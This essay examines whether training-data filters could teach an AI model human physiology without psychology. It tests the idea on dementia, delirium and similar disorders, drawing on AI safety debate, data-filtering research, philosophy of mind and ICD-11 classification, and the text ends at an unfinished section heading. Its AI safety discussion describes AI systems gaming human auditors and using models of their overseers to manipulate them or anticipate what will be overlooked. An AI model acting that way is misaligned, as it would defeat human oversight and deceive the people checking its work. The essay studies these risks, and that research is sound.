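# Dementia, delirium and similar disorders as a test of physiology-only filters for AI training data

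## What is a physiology-only filter, and why test it on these disorders?

A physiology-only filter is a rule for selecting an AI system's training texts so that the system learns human biology but not human psychology. The idea comes from AI safety, where some researchers want a system that can do scientific work on disease while learning as little as possible about how people think, feel and respond to influence.

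Liver failure is a hard case for a rule that keeps biology and drops psychology. A healthy liver clears ammonia, a waste product of digestion, out of the blood. When the liver fails, ammonia builds up and reaches the brain, causing a condition called hepatic encephalopathy. The first sign may be that the patient can no longer do simple sums, so a doctor may first detect the condition by asking the patient to subtract. A textbook page on the condition describes both the chemical cause and the mental symptom, often in one sentence, and it isn't obvious how the rule should apply to that sentence.

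Call a condition like this, with a bodily cause and largely mental or behavioural signs, a border disorder.

### Why withhold knowledge of minds?

In the 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers with ties to DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for caution about human models. They used the term for anything in an AI system that represents what people want, approve of or do. The post is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with roughly human breadth of ability. It does not propose filtering medical texts, but it gives the reasons why someone might want to.

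Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about auditing. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and people check the design before it is built. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about the checkers, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If it also has an accurate picture of what the checkers approve of, it may have put some of its effort into making the design look good, and the checkers can't tell how much. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material, whose score becomes a worse measure of understanding as it rises. They concede that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem, because developers who repeatedly reject flawed designs and debug the system will tend to end up with versions that fool them. But that pressure acts between versions of the system instead of inside it, and Kumar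 and Garrabrant expect it to be weaker.

A second group of hazards comes from mistakes in building the system. If a bug makes it pursue the wrong goal without limit, a goal about abstract puzzles seems less terrible than a goal about human preferences with the sign flipped. If the system starts doing things its operators would disapprove of, a good psychological model helps it guess what they will overlook. And if it holds an accurate copy of human values, outsiders can threaten those values to gain leverage over it. Kumar and Garrabrant also say that, in the space of possible designs, a system that models people accurately is close to one that uses the model to manipulate them. This concern has since appeared in empirical psychology, where *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) starts from the possibility that AI systems influence beliefs and behaviour in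 ways that bypass conscious awareness.

The post also warns that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system built to predict goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own. According to the post, the second hazard adds only a little risk. For a filter on medical texts, auditing and manipulation matter most, because both depend directly on what the system knows about people.

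One commenter found the argument about close neighbours unconvincing, arguing that a police analyst who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes will go unsolved has not come close to building a machine that commits the perfect crime. That seems right for a small model with a single output. It is less reassuring for a general system that has learned from a large share of what people have written and can use that knowledge in other ways.

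### What would it cost?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that manipulation was a real concern but rejected the main thrust of the argument. He reasoned that an AI system could do very many things, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of candidates, so ten bits would narrow 1,024 possible behaviours to one. The most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly. But a system with that much information about what people want understands people very well, which is the thing to be avoided. Withholding that information limits how useful the system can be.

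Shah could imagine accepting that ceiling only in unusual circumstances, either very strong global coordination or a single developer so far ahead that other developers' more useful systems didn't matter. Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded much of this point, listing usefulness first among the difficulties. They add that people may struggle to specify a task properly to a system that doesn't understand them. They also point out that even abstract puzzles carry traces of their designers; a corpus of liver research would carry many more.

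In later replies, Garrabrant came to think that his strongest reason was one he had left out of the post, which was that it could make oversight easier. He thought it would be very hard to separate safe reasoning about people from dangerous reasoning about people. Separating all reasoning about people from reasoning about subjects like transistors or scanning technology looked more feasible to him, so an overseer might draw the line there and treat any thought about people as an alarm. He admitted that he had no concrete plan for what to do with a system kept from thinking about people, and he gave only a small but not negligible probability that such systems would be enough to get the world through the risks of advanced AI.

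Shah favoured applying AI to physics and engineering over sales and marketing. He thought that how much a system needs to model people is a matter of degree and depends largely on its task. He also doubted that a system would stay ignorant of people, because one far more capable than humans, if it had goals of its own, would have reason to learn about the humans around it and could do so quickly.

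Medicine is a hard case in this disagreement because, unlike Garrabrant's examples of safe subjects, it involves people. A physiology-only filter therefore has to choose which parts of human biology to keep. Excluding all of medicine would avoid that problem, but curing disease is among the benefits that supporters of science-only AI most want from it.

Another exchange in the same discussion bears on how strict the filter should be. One participant doubted that anyone could avoid modelling humans, because human purposes shape practically every concept people use, except possibly quantum field theory. The reply was that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, and that a definition of "human-independent" that permits only fundamental physics is wrong. For medical text, this suggests two standards. A broad standard would remove all mental content, including the names of symptoms and cognitive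 test scores. A narrow standard would remove only explanations of behaviour in terms of mental states and knowledge of how to influence people. The description of the patient who can't subtract fails the broad standard and probably passes the narrow one.

### How a filter works, and how to score it

A language model trains on a body of text called a training corpus. It learns to predict the next piece of text from what came before, and in doing so picks up whatever knowledge in the corpus helps with prediction. A data filter removes unwanted text from the corpus before training. It usually relies on a classifier, a smaller program trained on labelled examples, to score how likely each piece of text is to be of the unwanted kind. The filter then removes anything that scores above a chosen threshold.

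Rathi and Radford (2026) give a clear example of the procedure in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They divide capabilities into a "forget" set, which the model should lack, and a "retain" set, which it should keep at close to the normal level. They run a classifier over a large collection of educational web pages, filter out what belongs to the forget set, train models of several sizes on the remainder and test them on both sets. Their forget set is medicine, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models of the size they could train would have been too weak in dangerous subjects for filtering to show any effect. Their retain set includes biology, a closely related subject that the filter should leave in. They compare document-level filtering, which keeps or drops each text whole, with token-level filtering, which removes or masks single words or word pieces and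 keeps the rest of the text.

A classifier's precision is the share of the material it flags that is unwanted, and its recall is the share of all unwanted material that it flags. Retention is the share of the wanted biology that stays in the corpus after filtering, and leakage is the share of the unwanted mental content that stays. If recall and leakage are measured in the same units, leakage equals 1 minus recall.

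An invented corpus of 1,000 passages contains 800 on biology and 200 on psychology. At a high threshold, the classifier flags 150 psychology passages and 30 biology passages that it misclassifies as psychology. At a low threshold, it flags 190 of each.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Passages flagged | 180 | 380 |
| Precision | 150 of 180 (83%) | 190 of 380 (50%) |
| Recall | 150 of 200 (75%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
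| Leakage | 50 of 200 (25%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Retention | 770 of 800 (96%) | 610 of 800 (76%) |

Lowering the threshold cuts leakage from 25% to 5% but also removes a fifth of the biology. Rathi and Radford mostly chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall. On the invented numbers, that rule would pick the high threshold (0.79 against 0.66), which lets a quarter of the psychology through. Someone more worried about manipulation than about losing biology might well choose the lower one.

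A model might also learn more from a few per cent of leftover psychology than that text's share of the corpus suggests, in which case leakage understates the problem. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents containing occasional French phrases, and that researchers could still get basic French out of it.

Retention can mislead too, because a high figure for the whole corpus can hide heavy losses among border disorders. This is the main reason to look at these disorders separately. Suppose that 40 of the 800 biology passages describe border disorders, and that all 30 biology passages lost at the high threshold come from those 40. Retention would be 96% over the whole corpus but only 25% for border disorders. Errors could easily cluster this way, since these are the biology passages with the most mental vocabulary.

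### The six disorders

The six differ in how fast they come on and in how well doctors understand the bodily cause.

- Dementia is a lasting decline in memory, reasoning or other mental abilities, severe enough to interfere with daily life. It arises from diseases that damage the brain, most often Alzheimer's disease, in which abnormal proteins accumulate and nerve cells die.
- Delirium is a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness that develops over hours or days and tends to come and go. Infection, surgery, drugs and withdrawal from alcohol can all bring it on.
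- In autoimmune encephalitis the immune system attacks the brain, often by way of antibodies against proteins on nerve cells. Patients may have seizures and memory loss, and some first come to a doctor with agitation or with psychosis, a state with hallucinations (perceptions without a stimulus) or delusions (fixed false beliefs).
- Parkinson's psychosis is psychosis in someone with Parkinson's disease, which destroys cells that make the chemical messenger dopamine. Seeing people or animals who aren't there is typical; the disease itself and the drugs that treat it can both contribute.
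- Epilepsy-related behavioural change covers the fear, confusion, automatic movements, low mood or psychosis that can occur before, during, after or between seizures. The seizures themselves are bursts of abnormal electrical activity in the brain.
- Hepatic encephalopathy, the case of the failing liver, runs from slips of attention and arithmetic through disorientation to coma.

### The test

A physiology-only filter has to pass a test with two parts. A system trained on the filtered corpus should still be able to work out what causes each disorder, how it progresses, what might treat it and whether a treatment has worked. It should also lack a model of the mind, meaning the knowledge that would let it predict, explain or influence what people think, feel and do. Passing only one part is trivial, since a filter could remove nothing to pass the first or everything to pass the second.

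Both parts concern the trained system, whereas retention and leakage are counts of text. The counts are much easier to obtain, but they can be misleading. Losing one sentence that links a blood level to a patient's state may matter more than losing fifty about the structure of the liver, because that sentence explains why anyone measures the level.

Bone fractures and phobias would be too easy a test for a physiology-only filter. Doctors see a fracture on an X-ray, describe it by where and how the bone has broken, and judge the treatment by whether the bone heals. A filter could remove every mental word from that description and lose almost nothing except the patient's report of pain. Doctors recognise a phobia by fear and avoidance, and the usual treatment works by changing how the person responds to the feared thing. A filter would remove nearly the whole entry, apart from symptoms like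 a racing heart, as its rule requires. Even a crude list of forbidden words could sort these two correctly, so success on them wouldn't show where a filter draws the line between physiological and mental content, or how much damage it does in the process.

No published experiment appears to have tested a physiology-only filter on the six disorders. The closest is Rathi and Radford's work, in which filtering substantially reduced medical ability with little loss of other abilities. But their filter separates medicine from biology, so it would treat all six disorders as medicine and remove them along with the fracture and the phobia. A physiology-only filter has to separate physiology from psychology within the description of a single illness. In the numerical example, every passage was labelled as biology or psychology before it reached the classifier. A sentence that reports a patient's ammonia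 level and her failed subtraction has no such label, and someone has to decide what it counts as before precision, recall or leakage can be measured for it.

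## What counts as a model of the mind in a medical text?

Medical writing about the six border disorders contains at least five kinds of mental content, and some would teach an AI system far more about people than others would. The word "confusion" on a chart and a tip for coaxing a frightened patient to take a tablet are both mental content, but only the tip would help someone manipulate a person. The examples below are invented, but a doctor or nurse might write any of them.

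- Symptom names are words or short phrases for a mental or behavioural sign, such as "inattention" in a note on delirium or "agitation" in a note on autoimmune encephalitis.
- Test scores record how a patient did on a set task. A man with dementia recalls one word out of three after five minutes. A woman with hepatic encephalopathy needs 95 seconds to join up numbered dots, against 40 seconds the month before.
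- Reports of experience and belief describe what a patient perceives, feels or thinks is true. A man with Parkinson's psychosis sees a dog asleep by the door every evening. A woman with epilepsy feels a rush of dread just before her seizures.
- Explanations by mental states account for what someone did by what they believed, wanted or felt. A woman with dementia accuses her son of theft because she has forgotten moving her purse and knows that he was the only visitor.
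- Knowledge of influence covers ways to calm, persuade or deceive. A ward guide on delirium advises nurses to approach from the front, give the date and place, and not argue. A carer keeps a man with dementia indoors by telling him that the buses have stopped for the night.

The boundary is unclear, mostly because some symptom names include what a mental state is about. Borsboom, Cramer and Kalis (2019), in *Brain disorders?*, call this intentional information. "Contamination fear" includes it, unlike "fear" alone. They point out that DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines craving in alcohol use disorder as a strong urge or desire to use alcohol, so the object of the desire is part of the symptom. A filter that allows all symptom names will also allow some mentions of beliefs and desires.

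### An invented case

Anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis is a form of autoimmune encephalitis in which antibodies attack a protein that nerve cells use to receive signals. This case is invented:

> A 25-year-old woman with no psychiatric history became agitated and stopped sleeping. She heard her neighbours discussing her through the wall. She taped over the electric sockets because she believed they held microphones. On the fifth day she scored 17 out of 30 on a test of memory and attention, and that night she had a seizure. Her spinal fluid contained antibodies against the NMDA receptor, and a scan showed a teratoma on her left ovary. She refused a drip until a nurse let her check the seal on the bag. After surgery and drugs to suppress her immune system, her confusion cleared as the antibody level fell.

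The details are typical of the illness. *Cycloid psychosis as a psychiatric expression of anti‐NMDAR encephalitis* reviews published cases of 200 patients with a median age of 25. Of these, 81% were female and 39% had an ovarian teratoma, a tumour that can contain several kinds of tissue. The clinical review *Autoimmune encephalitis* describes delirium, memory loss and seizures within days of the first psychiatric signs.

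| Phrase | Marking |
|---|---|
| A 25-year-old woman | Biology |
| with no psychiatric history | Symptom name (here, the absence of symptoms) |
| became agitated | Symptom name |
| stopped sleeping | Both biology and symptom name |
| heard her neighbours discussing her through the wall | Report of experience |
| taped over the electric sockets because she believed that they held microphones | Explanation by a mental state, with a report of belief inside it |
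| scored 17 out of 30 on a test of memory and attention | Test score |
| had a seizure | Biology |
| spinal fluid contained antibodies against the NMDA receptor | Biology |
| a scan showed a teratoma on her left ovary | Biology |
| refused a drip until a nurse let her check the seal on the bag | Knowledge of influence |
| surgery and drugs to suppress her immune system | Biology |
| her confusion cleared as the antibody level fell | Both biology and symptom name |

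Without "confusion", the last phrase contains only a falling number and no result. The review of 200 cases also depended on mental description. It began with 335 reports of patients who had psychotic symptoms and whose spinal fluid contained the antibodies, so a laboratory had already confirmed every diagnosis. The reviewers still had to email the doctors who wrote the reports to learn what the psychosis had been like, and they could use only the cases for which someone replied.

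The sentence about the drip contains no word for a belief or a feeling, except perhaps "refused", and no explanation of why checking the seal worked. Most readers will immediately infer that the woman feared poison.

### Which kinds carry the hazards?

The broad standard removes all five kinds, while the narrow standard removes only explanations by mental states and knowledge of influence. In the invented case, the broad standard cuts every phrase marked as mental, including the two that are also biology. The narrow standard cuts the sentences about the sockets and the drip.

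Kumar and Garrabrant's use of the term "human models" gives some support to the broad standard. They include attempts to model or imitate aspects of human cognition and behaviour even where nobody is trying to capture human preferences, so a table of memory scores might qualify. But their reasons for caution, especially manipulation and the gaming of human checks, concern knowledge of what people believe, want and are likely to miss, and a score of 17 out of 30 provides almost none of that knowledge. Test scores still carry some risk, because a test's published norms show how much an ordinary person can hold in mind or how quickly attention fades, and a system could exploit those limits. However, these norms reveal much less about people than an account of why they do what they do.

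Explanations by mental states are more dangerous because people can easily use them to influence behavior. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the standard account of how such explanations work, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. An observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett adds that this method works on most mammals most of the time, and that people can use it to "design better traps" by reasoning about what an animal knows, prefers and wants to avoid. Someone who can explain why an animal avoids a trap already knows most of what they need to build one that it won't avoid.

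The nurse with the sealed bag used the same method for a kind purpose. A filter that removed advice on handling patients but kept explanations of their behavior would therefore achieve little, so the narrow standard is right to treat the two together.

### Can a system learn the rest from what the narrow standard keeps?

One objection to the narrow standard is that it keeps material from which a system could learn what the filter has removed. Deleting the explanation from the sentence about the sockets might leave "She said that the sockets held microphones. She taped over them." Both sentences pass the narrow standard, the first as a report of belief and the second as behaviour, and the reader still understands why she taped over the sockets.

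Borsboom and colleagues give a reason to expect this to happen often. In one of their examples, a person believes that the CIA is spying on them, closes the curtains and withdraws from other people. The behaviour makes sense because of what the belief is about. Likewise, fear of contamination gives a person a reason to wash, but not to binge eat. A corpus with thousands of such pairs would show which beliefs go with which actions, even if none of its texts explained the connection.

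Dennett partly supports the idea that psychotic patients are a poor guide to healthy minds. He concedes that his method stops giving clear answers even in mild cognitive pathology, such as self-deception, where nobody can say exactly which beliefs to attribute to a person. *The evolution of misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009) also separates delusions, which it attributes to a breakdown in the machinery of belief, from the errors that this machinery produces when working normally. Someone who wanted to mislead a healthy engineer would learn more from the normal errors than from delusions.

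But the breakdown usually affects only part of a patient's thinking. Dennett's example is a man who falsely believes there is a snake on the barstool because he truly believes that he seems to see one, that he is in a bar, and that the stool is a yard away. A hallucination may cause the false belief, but the belief also depends on true ones. Borsboom and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Donald Davidson, make the related point that a fear looks disproportionate only against a background of proportionate fears. The woman with the sockets was wrong about the microphones but understood what tape does. A system trained on her case would learn something about ordinary means and ends as well as delusion.

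The objection is much weaker against symptom names and test scores. The cycloid psychosis review found delusions in 75% of its patients and hallucinations in 69%. Nobody could predict from those figures what any patient would do next, because they leave out what the delusions were about. This suggests amending the narrow standard to keep the statement that a patient had delusions, but drop either their content or the action that followed from it. Removing either one removes the lesson about motives and leaves the medical fact that the patient was deluded.

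Borsboom and colleagues note that clinicians almost always identify delusions by their content. Under the amendment, a system that never saw this content would have to rely on the label. It couldn't check a diagnosis or notice that a particular disease tends to produce a particular sort of false belief. A capable system might still fill in the missing content from other sources, and experiments would be needed to find out.

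### Could descriptions of the brain replace the mental terms?

Someone who prefers the broad standard could propose translating mental terms instead of deleting them. If "hallucination" and "inattention" are only rough names for brain states, an editor could replace them with exact descriptions of those states and lose nothing. Philosophers of mind have long debated whether such a translation exists.

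Reduction, in the strict sense that most of this literature uses, requires a particular kind of match between two sciences. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, set the requirement out as a pattern of laws. Suppose psychology has a law that inattention leads to errors in subtraction:

S₁ → S₂

To reduce this law to neurology, a scientist has to find brain states P₁ and P₂ such that

S₁ ↔ P₁, S₂ ↔ P₂, and P₁ → P₂

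The double arrows are bridge laws, which state that, as a matter of natural law, a person is inattentive if and only if their brain is in state P₁. Given these laws, P₁ could replace "inattention" in every sentence of the corpus.

Hilary Putnam argued in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) that pain was unlikely to be a brain state. The brain state would have to occur in every mammal, reptile and octopus in pain, and in no possible creature that couldn't feel pain. If even one psychological term, such as "hungry", applied to both a mammal and an octopus but corresponded to different brain chemistry in each, the claim that every mental state is a brain state would be false. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisability" for the idea that a single mental state can take many physical forms.

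Fodor used money to explain why this blocks reduction. Every payment is a physical event, but some payments involve strings of wampum, some involve banknotes and some involve signing a cheque. A physical description covering all of them would be a long list joined by "or", and physics has no laws about the things on that list as a group. He expected psychology to stand in the same relation to neurology:

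S₁ ↔ P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ

On this view, each episode of inattention is a brain event, but no description of the brain means "inattention". Fodor said that even with brains in plain view "we wouldn't know what to look for", because neurology lacks the categories for sorting brain events by their psychological role.

The six disorders are weaker evidence than they seem for multiple realisation, in which one mental state has several physical forms. Multiple causes are common in medicine and don't by themselves show this. Ammonia, infection and antibodies can all cause confusion, but they might do so by disturbing the same brain network in the same way. Confusion would then have many causes but a single physical form.

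The best-known reply to Putnam and Fodor would help the filter if it worked. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted that mental states take many physical forms but drew the opposite conclusion from theirs. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every green sample on record were jadeite, the records would give us no evidence about nephrite, so "jade is green" is really two laws that need separate evidence. Kim thought that pain might be like jade. There would then be no general science of pain, only separate theories of human pain, reptile pain and so on, each tied to its own physical structure. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, denied that multiple realisation disqualifies psychological kinds as scientific ones. A medical editor could leave that dispute unsettled, because medicine is almost entirely about one species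 and a translation that held only for humans would be good enough.

A translation limited to one species may still be too broad. Kim allowed that the neural basis of pain could change within a single organism over time. Dementia steadily alters the structure of the brain, so a translation for a mild case might fail for a severe one. Borsboom and colleagues argue that if two people both believe the CIA is watching them, their brains may code the belief differently, so that no single description would fit both.

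"Inattention" seems easier to translate into a description of the brain than "hallucination". Inattention has no content, and doctors can measure it as missed signals on a simple task, so a human brain measure that tracks it closely seems possible. But if a patient reports a dog by the door, even a perfect description of the patient's brain leaves out whether the dog is there, so translating "hallucination" would also require facts about the room. Those facts are physical too, so the need for them doesn't support keeping the mental vocabulary.

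Borsboom and colleagues also point out a practical obstacle to reducing symptoms to biology. Researchers find the brain correlates of a symptom by first sorting people with the ordinary symptom terms, so the biological description "piggybacks" on the mental one. A real reduction needs an independent way to identify the biological state. Their example of success is general paralysis of the insane, a form of late syphilis, where a laboratory can identify the bacterium without knowing how patients behave. The same is true of antibodies against the NMDA receptor. But in both cases the laboratory identifies the cause of the disease, which doesn't provide a biological definition of symptoms such as delusions.

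Borsboom and colleagues were mainly arguing about conditions such as depression, in which they think symptoms cause one another and may have no single bodily cause. The former leaders of the US National Institute of Mental Health, whom they quote, expected new tests to turn mental disorders into "brain circuit disorders". This dispute doesn't affect the six border disorders, because each already has a bodily cause of some kind. They are among the best candidates in medicine for biological description, but their symptoms are still hard to translate into biological terms.

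Dennett goes further and argues that a purely physical description would miss real patterns. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares. If they don't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed one of these patterns. It is harder to say whether Dennett thinks beliefs exist. *True Believers* calls belief perfectly objective, but Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* discusses a later sketch of his in which there are strictly no beliefs and talk of them is merely "practically indispensable". The case for mental terms in a medical corpus needs only a more modest claim. No neurologist can predict behaviour from physics as the Martians can, so a corpus without mental terms would lose patterns that nobody can yet state in any other way.

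Mental terms can also be translated into descriptions of functional roles, which would defeat the filter. Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, meaning that what makes it pain is its causes, its interactions with other states, and the behaviour it leads to. Such a role can be described without mental words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these descriptions "topic-neutral". A hallucination might become "a state that arises with no matching object present and causes the reports, eye movements and actions that the object would normally cause". That description would get past any list of forbidden mental words. It is still a piece of psychology, and a corpus full of such descriptions would be a model of the mind in neutral vocabulary.

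### What follows for a word-by-word filter

A filter that judges words one at a time will remove some text about physiology and keep some text about the mind. Biology borrows heavily from the language of the mind. Memory B cells are immune cells that respond faster to a second infection. An antibody "recognises" its target, an overdose can cause respiratory depression, and a laboratory protocol may call for gentle agitation of a sample. A crude filter would strip all of these from the biology of autoimmune encephalitis, where memory B cells and antibodies are much of the subject. Wrongly removing physiology is the easier error to fix, since a classifier that considers the neighbouring words could learn to distinguish memory cells from memory complaints.

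The opposite error, leaving in text that should be removed, is harder to avoid. The nurse who let the patient check the seal was using persuasion, but no single word in the sentence shows this. The sockets and the tape are household objects. The narrow standard requires removing the connection between a belief and an action, which the text may not state. If a filter masks only "believed" in the original sentence, any reader can fill the gap. A token-level filter could still work if it removed whole phrases and treated belief and action as a pair, removing either "microphones" or "taped over the electric sockets" and keeping the other.

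The broad standard is easier to apply word by word, but it damages the text more. It would turn the end of the invented case into "her ___ cleared as the antibody level fell". Because there is no brain description to fill the gap, readers would learn that a treatment worked but not what it treated.

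## Do medical classifications show where neurology ends and psychiatry begins?

Sorting a medical text word by word is difficult, but medicine already has catalogues that divide diseases into neurological and psychiatric ones. The easiest physiology-only filter to build would use one of these catalogues and delete everything listed as psychiatric. The developer wouldn't have to decide what counts as mental content, because doctors and librarians would already have done so. This works only if the catalogue lists mental content under psychiatry.

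Four catalogues are obvious candidates:

- ICD-11, the eleventh revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, supplies codes for diagnoses and causes of death. Chapter 6 covers mental disorders and chapter 8 covers diseases of the nervous system.
- DSM-5-TR, the 2022 revision of the American psychiatric manual, covers only mental disorders.
- MeSH (Medical Subject Headings) is a tree of topics that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index journal articles. It has one branch for nervous system diseases and another for mental disorders.
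- UMLS (Unified Medical Language System), from the same library, links terms from many medical vocabularies and gives each concept a broad "semantic type", such as "Disease or Syndrome".

ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR codes describe patients, MeSH headings describe whole articles, and UMLS types describe the concepts that words refer to. Most web pages have none of these labels, so a developer would need software to assign them, and that software would add errors of its own.

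### How dementia came to have two places in ICD-11

The previous edition, ICD-10, already placed dementia on both sides. Jessen and Broich (2025) compare the old and new codes in *Dementia*. ICD-10 listed dementia in Alzheimer disease as F00, in the mental chapter, and Alzheimer disease itself as G30, in the neurological chapter. While drafting ICD-11, the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed moving all the dementia categories to the neurological chapter.

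In February 2017, the American Association for Geriatric Psychiatry (AAGP, 2017) objected that the move would make it harder for patients to see the specialists who treat the agitation and distress that often come with dementia. It blamed advocacy groups who held that dementia was not a mental disorder and that calling it one burdened patients with a "double stigma". The AAGP saw this as an attempt to separate the brain from the mind, and thought public education would be a better answer to stigma.

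Ten days later the International Psychogeriatric Association (IPA) sent a longer protest, *World Health Organization (WHO) ICD-11* (2017), which called it a paradox that a condition should stop being a mental illness once scientists understood its biology. On that principle, the whole ICD-10 block of "organic" mental disorders would have to leave the mental chapter, and every other mental illness could be expected to follow as research advanced. This is a good argument against using a known bodily cause as the dividing line. A filter that used it would delete a disorder one year and keep it the next because a laboratory had found an antibody, even if the descriptions of patients hadn't changed.

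But IPA said it was even more concerned about the practical consequences. It warned that psychiatrists in some countries, including the United States, would no longer be able to charge for treating dementia, and that there weren't enough neurologists to replace them. It added that neurology services usually concentrate on diagnosis and early treatment, while psychiatrists and geriatricians look after patients over the longer term.

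WHO gave way and returned dementia to the mental chapter, as Raimundo Mateos told IPA's members in *Response From World Health Organization (WHO)*. *Neurocognitive disorders in ICD-11* (Gaebel, Jessen and Kanba, 2018) describes many critical reactions from mental health professionals, who feared that treatment and care would suffer. A 2019 paper with the same title, by Gaebel, Reed and Jakob, calls the disagreement over the placement of the dementias settled.

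ICD-11 classifies a dementia separately from the disease that causes it. *Innovations and changes in the ICD-11 classification of mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* (Reed, First and colleagues, 2019) explains that chapter 6 classifies and describes the syndrome, meaning the pattern of symptoms, and other parts of ICD-11, usually chapter 8, classify the underlying disease. A man with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease can therefore have the code 6D80 for the dementia and 8A20 for the disease. Find-A-Code's *Neurocognitive disorders*, a commercial copy of the ICD-11 list, tells coders to classify the cause separately if they know it.

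Some neurologists still want all dementias classified in one chapter. Bassetti, writing as president of the European Academy of Neurology, hoped that future editions would put them under the nervous system because their bodily basis is clear. He described Alzheimer's as the exception, placed in chapter 8 while the other dementias remain in chapter 6. An editorial, *ICD-11 and mental disorders*, instead reports that the dementia diagnosis has moved to the neurological chapter. Neither account matches the codes, and someone writing a filter could make similar mistakes. Dementia due to Alzheimer disease is in chapter 6 with the other dementias, and Find-A-Code's *Disorders with neurocognitive impairment as a major feature* lists Lewy body disease and frontotemporal lobar degeneration in chapter 8 alongside Alzheimer disease.

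The more serious problem for a filter is that the two sides were arguing largely about who would treat patients, who would be paid for it and how the label would affect patients' reputations. IPA wrote that no modern school of psychiatry questioned the biological side of dementia. The resulting chapter number is therefore a poor guide to how much psychology a text on dementia contains.

A filter that sorted texts by ICD chapter could give arbitrary results. Bassetti notes that ICD-11 moved stroke to the neurological disorders after several decades among the circulatory diseases. The filter would then have started treating every text about stroke differently, although the texts had not changed.

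### What changed after ICD-10

Jessen and Broich welcome most of the changes to dementia in ICD-11, several of which add more mental description to the codes. Doctors can now record any dementia as mild, moderate or severe. They can also add separate codes for psychotic symptoms, low mood, anxiety, apathy, agitation or aggression, disinhibition and wandering. ICD-10 had codes for such symptoms, but they were in a separate chapter and doctors rarely used them. Jessen and Broich value the new codes because these symptoms account for much of the medical and nursing care patients need.

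Another addition is mild neurocognitive disorder, a decline that falls short of dementia. ICD-11 also allows "post-coordination", in which a doctor attaches one code to another. For example, dementia due to cerebrovascular disease (disease of the brain's blood vessels) is in chapter 6, and a doctor can attach a chapter 8 code to record which vascular disease caused it.

Jessen and Broich mainly criticize ICD-11 for not mentioning biomarkers. Spinal fluid tests and brain scans can already detect the proteins of Alzheimer's disease in ordinary clinical practice, and patients need such a test before they can receive the first drugs against one of those proteins. Jessen and Broich argue that biomarkers should define the cause, because a syndrome indicates only vaguely what is wrong in the brain. A version of ICD-11 revised this way would suit a physiology-only filter much better than the current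 version.

According to the review, chapter 6 contains written descriptions of the symptoms and causes of each dementia, while chapter 8 contains none. This is a particular problem for a filter, because deleting chapter 6 would remove the catalogue's account of causes as well as symptoms, leaving disease names and codes. Some mental information would remain, because doctors can attach a dementia severity rating to chapter 8's entries for Alzheimer disease, Lewy body disease and frontotemporal lobar degeneration.

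### Where the six disorders sit

ICD-11 handles the other border disorders similarly. Reed and colleagues list a grouping in chapter 6 for mental or behavioural syndromes secondary to diseases classified elsewhere. If a patient with epilepsy or autoimmune encephalitis becomes psychotic, a doctor can code the brain disease in chapter 8 and the psychosis in chapter 6. The table gives the main placements in each catalogue.

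| Disorder | ICD-11 | DSM-5-TR | MeSH | UMLS semantic type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | Syndrome in chapter 6 (6D80–6D8Z); causes mostly in chapter 8, such as Alzheimer disease (8A20) | Major neurocognitive disorder | Both nervous system diseases and mental disorders | Mental or Behavioral Dysfunction |
| Delirium | Chapter 6 (6D70); cause coded elsewhere | Delirium | Both nervous system diseases and mental disorders | Mental or Behavioral Dysfunction |
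| Autoimmune encephalitis | Chapter 8; psychosis, if present, in chapter 6 | Only its mental effects, such as psychotic disorder due to another medical condition | Nervous system and immune diseases | Disease or Syndrome |
| Parkinson's psychosis | Parkinson's disease in chapter 8; psychosis in chapter 6 | Psychotic disorder due to another medical condition | Two headings: Parkinson's under nervous system diseases, psychosis under mental disorders | One type for each half: Disease or Syndrome, and Mental or Behavioral Dysfunction |
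| Epilepsy-related behavioural change | Epilepsy in chapter 8; lasting mental syndromes in chapter 6 | Only the mental effects, named by symptom | Epilepsy under nervous system diseases; behaviour under separate headings | Disease or Syndrome for epilepsy |
| Hepatic encephalopathy | Digestive diseases; delirium, if present, in chapter 6 | Delirium due to another medical condition | Digestive and nervous system diseases | Disease or Syndrome |

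MeSH lists dementia and delirium each under a single heading that appears in both the neurological and mental branches. In ICD-11, dementia, Parkinson's psychosis and many cases of the other disorders require two codes, one for the mental syndrome and one for its cause. Hepatic encephalopathy and autoimmune encephalitis have no entry of their own in any of the mental branches, even though their first signs are often mental.

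Neither how much doctors know about a disorder's cause nor how much of its description is mental explains where the classifications place it. Doctors can confirm Alzheimer's disease with a protein test, yet MeSH lists it under both mental and neurological disorders because its heading is a subdivision of dementia. If the amount of mental description decided placement, hepatic encephalopathy would be in the mental branch with delirium. ICD-11 requires the core features of a neurocognitive disorder to be cognitive, according to Find-A-Code's reproduction of the rule. A committee has to judge which features are core, and it could easily have decided that failing at subtraction was a core feature of hepatic encephalopathy.

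### What would "remove the psychiatric branch" delete?

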